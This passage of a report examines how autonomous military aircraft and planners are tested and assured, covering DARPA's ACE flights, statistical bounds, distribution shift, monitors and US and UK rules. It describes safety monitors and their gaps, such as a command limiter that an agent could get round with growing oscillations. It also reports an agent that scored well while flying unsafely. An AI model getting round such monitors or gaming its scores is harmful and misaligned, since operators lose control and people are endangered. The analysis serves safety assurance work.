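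The proof assumed that every move uses 1 unit of fuel, and a million simulated flights under the same assumption would have found no failure either. A monitor that compares fuel use with the model would raise an alarm after one move home, but by then the aircraft is back at (3,1) with 3 units and needs 8 to get home. Turning round earlier, at (3,1) with 6 units, would not have saved it in that wind. To prevent the failure, someone had to learn about the wind before the flight or keep a larger fuel reserve.

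### Five stages of testing

Developers usually take a planner through stages that replace more and more of the simulator with real equipment.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What should stop the planner from advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The planner's code | Bad decisions, including rare ones | An upper bound on violations above the agreed limit |
| Hardware in the loop | The vehicle's computer and its connections | Late decisions, lost messages, mismatched units | A missed deadline, or a decision that differs from the software simulation |
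| Mixed live and virtual tests | The vehicle and the weather, with a simulated enemy | Errors in the model of the vehicle's motion | Motion outside the range that the simulator predicted |
| Restricted field trials | Other vehicles and crews, on a closed range | Trouble with real sensors, radios and people | A broken limit, or an intervention that nobody can explain |
| Monitored use | Everything | Conditions that nobody tested | Conditions outside the tested range, which should send the planner back to testing |

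Only software simulation supplies large numbers of missions. Bounding the violation rate at 0.1% takes 2,995 missions without a violation, far more than a flight-test programme could normally afford. The later stages therefore mainly test the simulator. For example, one flight that burns twice the predicted fuel is enough to show that the simulator is wrong.

Teams should write down the stopping conditions before each stage, because a team that has already booked the range will be tempted to explain a failure away. They should also return the planner to software simulation whenever they change it.

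### Making the simulator match the vehicle

Machine-learning pilots depend on simulators because real flights supply too little training data and much of the military data is classified. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that more of what an agent learns carries over to real flight when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones.

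System identification estimates a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real vehicle. Engineers fly set manoeuvres, record the commands and the resulting motion, and adjust the parameters until the simulator reproduces the recorded motion. They then check the simulator against flights they did not use for the fit.

The fit can still fail outside the measured conditions. Suppose the supply aircraft flies through the air at 20 m/s and burns fuel at a constant rate. A 5 m/s headwind cuts its ground speed to 15 m/s, so it uses 20/15 = 1.33 units of fuel per cell instead of 1. If engineers measured only these two cases and fitted a straight line to them, the simulator would predict 1.67 units per cell in a 10 m/s headwind. The actual fuel use would be 20/10 = 2 units per cell, the doubling that strands the aircraft.

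Randomised simulation, also called domain randomisation, picks new random values for the uncertain parameters in each run, so that the policy has to cope with all of them. Suppose each move home uses between 1 and 1.5 units in the simulator, and the planner learns to reserve 1.5 units for every cell. It can still deliver to (3,1), where it arrives with exactly the 6 units it needs to return. In a wind that doubles consumption to 2 units per move, it would run out one cell from base. Widening the range to 2 units would cover that wind but, like the doubled reserve for gusts, would put (3,1) out of reach. Somebody has to choose the range, and one that is too wide produces an overly cautious planner.

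In 2019 OpenAI trained a policy entirely in randomised simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, then used it on a real robot hand with mixed success. The hand solved the cube in 60% of trials when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, but in only 20% when it took 26.

To measure the remaining gap, testers can fly a mission, rerun it in the simulator with the same commands and recorded weather, and compare a safety-relevant quantity such as fuel use. If they do this for 59 independent missions and the real aircraft never burns more than 0.7 units above the simulated figure, the same calculation as for 59 clean missions applies. They can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future flights under the same conditions will stay within that margin. The staff can then add 0.7 units to the fuel reserve. Comparing averages would hide the excess, because flights that burn more than simulated and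 flights that burn less cancel out.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) took machine-learned pilots from a simulator to a full-size fighter in about three years. It began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in simulated one-against-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena around open-source flight-dynamics software that ran much faster than real time. APL also supplied practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level, and the most advanced had learned by playing against earlier versions of itself.

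Eight teams competed. In the August 2020 final, the winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. It usually won within moments by firing very accurately as the two aircraft met. Five wins out of five would show, at 95% confidence, only that the agent would win at least 55% of such fights against that pilot.

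The simulator also favoured the agent. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that giving the agents "perfect state information" was unrealistic. A real aircraft must estimate its opponent's position from sensors, and a gun attack at fighter-jet speed leaves little room for error. The early simulations also had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could therefore have learned to win with turns that would break a real jet. The developers added structural limits before the live flights.

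### Learned pilots on the X-62A

In 2021, Johns Hopkins APL expected simulated team fights, then tests on small-scale aircraft, and then an L-39 jet trainer flown by AI against real opponents in late 2023 and 2024. DARPA instead skipped the small-scale phase and went straight to the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that later tested the Guardrails filter. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

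In December 2022, four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL) flew their agents on a real aircraft, the X-62A, against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, so a bad decision could not cause a collision with the opponent. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, including flights of its own agents for longer-range combat. Engineers could swap agents in minutes and fly an updated one within hours.

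Several layers of protection made this pace possible:

- **Safety pilots:** They sat in the aircraft and could disconnect the agent independently.
- **Safety trips:** This system monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft in a safe state. The Air Current dates its core to the late 1990s, long before anyone installed machine learning on the jet.
- **Stopping rules:** Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.
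- **Gradual build-up:** The agent flew defensively before it attacked.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that, according to DARPA's video, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Hefron declined to say who won because the results are classified. Dogfight tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* programme page.

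The protections also partly justify skipping the small-scale phase. Pilots and an older monitor guarded the aircraft, so the safety of each flight did not depend on the agent alone. But this makes the clean record weaker evidence that an agent would be safe without them.

The programme also made only 21 test flights, between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Even if one version had flown all 21 without a violation, its violation rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. No single version flew them all, because the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the testing. The flights are therefore better evidence for the test method than for any particular agent.

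### Mismatches found in flight

Hefron said after the first flights that the team had met no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI gives an example. Before live flight, its agent was expected to win more than 90% of simulated fights that it started on the attack and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. In early flight tests, pilots found that it closed too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance, which engineers built into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. An agent can evidently pass a test of how often it wins while flying in a way that a pilot considers unsafe, because the score does not account for that way of flying.

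A learned pilot also flew an uncrewed aircraft during this period, the XQ-58A, in July 2023. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe a hazard analysis that the test team carried out beforehand. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections around it could cope. They found three gaps:

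- The command limiter clipped each command to a permitted range but did not check combinations or history. An agent could therefore have rolled the aircraft left and right in growing swings while every single command stayed within its limit.
- Testers could not easily change the altitude and airspeed limits at which the aircraft switched the agent off. They could test the switch-off only by flying to the real limits.
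- The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, which did not always mean that the agent was in control.

None of these gaps concerns the neural network, and more simulated dogfights would not have revealed them. Bowers and Thomas judged the protections "effective but imperfect". The team had to cover some gaps with test procedures because the design was already fixed, so they recommend doing the analysis during design.

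### From the X-62A to combat drones

Later X-62A tests were meant to speed up the move from simulator to aircraft. For the Have Remy programme, Lockheed Martin trained a missile-evasion agent in billions of simulated missions, and Test Pilot School students flew it at more than 100 test points. Engineers fed its real behaviour back into the simulator and delivered updates within hours. The company says this showed "robust sim-to-real transfer". According to The Aviationist (2026), the company's statement leaves unclear whether the flights formed repeated cycles of flying and fixing or a single sequence. This matters because only flights after the last fix test the final agent.

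In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to find their targets instead of relying on simulated ones. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). If these were 27 independent attempts and all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5%. A parallel programme tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

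The Air Force has also converted ordinary F-16s into test aircraft under its VENOM programme, and an AI agent was flying one of them by July 2026. Pilots stay in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. DARPA plans to use these jets for multi-aircraft fights beyond visual range. Its outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether such agents can be trusted in the confusion of war.

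Drones meant for combat are moving faster than that caution might suggest. The Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and they are to fly alongside crewed fighters:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anduril's YFQ-44A makes its first flight test, semi-autonomously |
| April 2026 | A General Atomics YFQ-42 crashes |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot takes control of a YFQ-44A in flight |
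| November 2026 | The Air Force announces a flight of the XQ-67A over the Nevada test range to try autonomous teaming |
| November 2026 | Military Times reports the first multi-aircraft formation and first long-range air-combat tactics, using Shield AI's Hivemind software |

These entries draw on *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025), *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming* (Singsit, 2026), and *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes plans to fly the drones with crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. Four of the drones are now in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's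 *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

General Atomics' president attributed the YFQ-42 crash to a glitch in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A proof about the planner would not have prevented the crash unless the proof's model included the autopilot and its fault.

### How far a bound can shift

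Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from Norway's defence research establishment, warns that air-combat agents can fail in environments only slightly different from the one they learned in. A statistical bound can still hold under some shift if we know how large the shift is.

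The usual measure is total variation distance, e, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The mission breaks a limit" is one such event. Its probability in the field therefore exceeds its probability in the tests by at most e:

field violation rate ≤ test violation rate + e.

If e is 0.05, the 1.5% bound from 200 clean test missions becomes 6.5% in the field.

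Suppose 80% of test missions are calm, 15% have a crosswind and 5% have a headwind, while the field figures are 75%, 15% and 10%. Here e is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.05 + 0 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05. No condition is more than twice as common in the field as in the tests, so the violation rate can at most double, to 3%, which is a tighter bound than 6.5%. The 6.5% bound is needed when the extra field missions might involve something that never occurred in the tests, such as a new kind of jamming, because all of those missions could fail.

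Both calculations assume that the aircraft responds to each condition in the field as it did in the tests. If the simulator has the wrong figure for the extra fuel burned in a headwind, e must also include that error. Small differences between the tests and the field also add up over several moves. If the conditions of each move differ by 0.01, independently of the other moves, e for the eight-move sortie to (3,1) and back can reach 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.08.

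Field data can show that e, the difference between simulated and field missions, is large, but can seldom show that it is small. If an alarm goes off in 2% of simulated missions and 12% of field missions, e is at least about 0.10, allowing for sampling error. Even if every alarm goes off at similar rates in both, the missions may still differ in ways that none of the alarms measures.

An enemy who adapts makes e even harder to estimate, because the field distribution then depends on the planner. Suppose the planner fails whenever someone jams it near the drop point, which happens in 1% of test missions. The planner has a 13% chance of completing 200 test missions without a failure. An enemy who discovers the weakness can jam every sortie, which raises e to at least 0.99 and the failure rate to 100%. Records of last month's missions don't show what the enemy will do next month. A proof that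 covers every enemy action on a list doesn't depend on e, but it holds only for the actions on that list.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Since nobody can list every change in advance, some systems try to detect unfamiliar conditions as they occur and switch to a backup controller. One kind of detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. Another compares several networks trained on the same task and raises an alarm when their outputs differ. A third learns to estimate how likely each input is and flags the unlikely ones.

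The likelihood a model assigns to an image can mislead about whether the image resembles its training data. In 2018, DeepMind researchers trained likelihood models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on. Later work suggested that simple images tend to score highly whatever they show. A drone's detector that relies on likelihood could therefore mistake smoke or a blank sky for familiar input.

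Detectors can also miss attacks designed to look normal, such as Panda's false navigation signals. False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a planner makes ten decisions a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it interrupts the mission six times a minute on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these interruptions but delay the response.

The headwind poses a more basic problem because a detector that looks only at the supply aircraft's position and fuel flags the danger too late. At (4,1) with 5 units of fuel, both inputs are familiar, so the detector flags nothing. One move later, the aircraft is at (3,1) with 3 units, a state that never occurs in safe still-air flights. The detector correctly flags this state, but the aircraft is already lost. A wind sensor or forecast would have helped more than a better detector.

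Comparing an agent's behaviour with the simulator's predictions can catch changes that the inputs alone don't reveal. The Have Remy tests included monitoring algorithms that measure how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in flight. Such a monitor needs to detect the difference while the aircraft can still recover safely.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for the next prediction. It works with any predictor, including a neural network. Suppose the supply aircraft's software predicts the fuel needed to get home, and testers record how far each prediction fell short on 99 flights. They sort these errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 units. If the next flight comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than 0.8 units.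 The aircraft can therefore add 0.8 units to each prediction as a margin.

In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind applied the idea to robots that plan with a language model. The model scores several possible next steps, and the robot keeps every step whose score passes a threshold set from earlier tasks. If more than one remains, it asks a person. A planning staff could use the same method to decide which drafts need a closer look.

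The guarantee weakens under distribution shift just as a violation bound does. If the new flight's distribution differs by e = 0.05, the guaranteed probability drops from 95% to 90%. In the headwind, the software at (4,1) would predict 5 units for the trip home and add 0.8, but the trip takes 10. If testers know how much more common each condition is in the field, they can give the matching test flights more weight. They cannot do this for a condition that never occurred in the tests.

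In 2021, the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another version, which widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. The long-run miss rate then approaches its target however the conditions change, even if an enemy chooses them. For a 5% target and a typical step size, the miss rate over T predictions differs from 5% by at most 20/T. It therefore can't exceed 7% over 1,000 predictions, but could be as high as 25% over 100.

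This guarantee holds only on average, so the misses may all come in the few minutes when the enemy attacks. The margin may also grow so wide that the only acceptable plan is to stay at base. The method also needs feedback on whether each prediction was right, and for a prediction about the whole trip home, that feedback comes only when the supply aircraft lands or runs out of fuel.

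## What evidence do armed forces require before use?

The main US rules on autonomous weapons require testing and senior review before use, but not formal proof. They do not cover software that only drafts plans for a staff.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select and attack targets on their own. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, which includes analysing any emergent behaviour. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

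- work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures"
- finish each attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator
- be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The few exceptions include supervised defences against incoming missiles.

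The Department of Defense's 2012 version stated that testing "will ensure" these results. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, called the new wording "a softer requirement". It is also more realistic, since successful tests can't rule out failures. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient". It lists minimum thresholds for risk and reliability as a research priority but sets none, so the approving officials have to judge each case. Outsiders can't easily tell what evidence has satisfied them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

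The phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" was also new in 2023. Someone has to decide what the enemy could practicably do, just as someone has to choose the list of enemy actions in a proof. The directive also explains that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a weapon can't pass simply by staying inactive.

After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, developers must test every further change to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must identify any new "operating states", and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system. Model checking uses similar terms, but the directive requires only that testers use the best methods available to the department, with simulation where feasible. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets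 or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

### Planning tools outside the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. This exempts the supply aircraft and probably a tool that drafts courses of action, but not a machine-learned pilot on an armed drone.

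Targeting software is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing and prioritising targets, so it covers software that does this inside a weapon. The same software at a headquarters might count as a planning aid. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller update to the definitions.

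Leaving staff tools out makes sense if the person who approves a plan can reliably catch its errors. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The subtle errors in DASH-2, such as the infrared weapon under cloud, support their concern.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so this section describes the 2023 requirements. The memorandum also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies, including planning tools, and set a deadline of 3 October for standard methods.

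### Test guidance in the US, NATO and Britain

The Pentagon published a manual on operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental tests in early 2025. Its AI office distinguishes between testing the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and the whole system in operational conditions. For a planning tool, tests with users matter as much as tests of the model, because a model's score for producing viable plans doesn't show how often officers approve its bad ones.

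In their 2021 AI strategy, NATO members committed to testing AI applications for safety, security and robustness throughout their life, within well-defined uses. The 2024 revision called for an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. These political commitments do not specify what results a system must achieve to pass, and certification remains largely a national matter.

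Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. It applies to AI throughout defence, including unarmed aircraft and staff planning tools as well as weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI, and it requires project teams to assess risks and plan assurance for the system's whole life.

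None of these documents requires formal proof before use, although a developer could submit a proof as part of the evidence. From 1991, however, a British defence standard called 00-55 required suppliers of safety-critical military software to use formal methods. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence replaced it with a standard that lets suppliers choose their methods but requires them to argue that the result is safe.

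### An assurance case for the supply aircraft

A safety case, or more broadly an assurance case, is an argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and ties each to a proof, a statistical bound, a test or a stated assumption.

Suppose the supply aircraft has a learned planner and a monitor that sends it home while it still has 0.7 units of fuel more than the trip should need. The main claim is that it can deliver to (3,1) without entering a closed cell or running out of fuel away from base. A simple case might look like this, with 95% confidence for both bounds:

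| Claim | Support | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the planner orders, the monitor keeps the aircraft out of cells marked closed and able to get home | An inductive invariant for this map, allowing for 0.7 units of extra fuel use | Proof |
| The flight computer runs the monitor correctly and on time | Trials of the real computer in simulated flight | Test |
| On at least 95% of flights, fuel use from any point to landing exceeds the model's figure by at most 0.7 units | 59 independent flights, all within 0.7 units | Statistical bound |
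| The navigation system reports the right cell | Trials with jamming on a closed range | Test |
| The enemy cannot jam more strongly than the testers did | An intelligence estimate | Assumption |
| The list of closed cells is complete | A staff check before each sortie | Assumption |
| The planner delivers on at least 98.5% of sorties | 200 simulated sorties, all successful | Statistical bound |

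The last claim excludes an aircraft that stays safe by never leaving base.

The proof covers every order the planner could give, but writing the case out shows that the evidence on fuel supports the main claim for only about 95% of flights. Proving more about the monitor would not raise that figure. The staff could raise it to 99% with 299 clean flights instead of 59, or they could keep a larger reserve.

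An assurance case can also give false comfort, because the people who prepare it usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, had missed the hazard behind the fire, and had left about 40% of the listed hazards open. A reviewer therefore needs to look for missing claims as well as check the evidence for the claims made.

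### Which claims an update reopens

An assurance case also shows what to recheck after a change:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Deliveries, whether the monitor still runs on time, and fuel use if the new planner flies differently |
| New monitor software | The proof and the computer trials |
| Newly closed cell | The list of cells, deliveries, and the proof if the closure lengthens a route home, as closing (2,0) would |
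| Heavier load | Fuel use and deliveries |
| New enemy jammer | The navigation trials and the assumption about jamming |

Fuel use is easy to overlook after retraining the planner. The 59 flights measured it under the old planner, and the aircraft might burn more fuel if the new one makes it turn more sharply or fly faster.

Checks in simulation take much less time than test flights. At the CONCORD simulator's speed, 200 sorties take less than 15 minutes. The Air Combat Evolution programme made 21 test flights in about ten months, and at that rate 59 flights would take more than two years. A programme that wants frequent updates should therefore structure its case so that most of the claims it has to recheck for a new planner can be checked in simulation.

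The monitor makes this possible because its proof still holds after the model is retrained. An unmonitored language model has no such proof, so each new version requires re-examining every claim based on tests of the old one.

### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon wants to field autonomous systems much faster. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will add its own component command.

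Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo sets a 1 October 2027 deadline for initial capability. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

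Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay is itself dangerous. The White House memorandum says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can protect troops and reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The argument is strongest for defensive weapons, since a base under drone attack may be better off with an interceptor that sometimes misses than with none. It is weaker for a planner whose errors could send friendly troops into an ambush.

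Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of many of the old system's barriers "long overdue" but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. Its January 2026 AI strategy required adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive test requirements not set by law. In May the Pentagon expanded the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. Kane and Chaudhry think rushed evaluation is self-defeating because operators will distrust and bypass a model whose failures nobody has identified.

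They also criticise the presidential memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. The memorandum does assign the standard test methods to the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. But the AI test range it proposes depends on future funding. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* similarly argues that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and recommends independent evaluation, a dedicated test range, and the staff and computing power to run them.

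The Pentagon's main independent test office is shrinking. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge its tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office with 46 government staff, about half the previous number, saying some of its work was redundant. The latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

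The defence policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would give the same office more work. It would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, along with criteria for verification and testing, whereas the directive is only department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Liang reports that the bill would also require ways to supervise and stop each system, records of how it selected targets, and a central repository of failures and near misses. The repository could help testers estimate how much field conditions differ from test conditions.

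The bill would also permit a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with "some test and evaluation authorities", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Testing inside the command could bring operators' experience to developers sooner. It could also put a headquarters facing a deadline in charge of some of the evidence about its own systems.

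In its June version, the House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to update its directive but left it more discretion. The committee also proposed regional test hubs, which could ease a shortage of test sites. The hubs remain in the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, which also has a section on an alternative test pathway for designated programmes. The two chambers still had differences to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).
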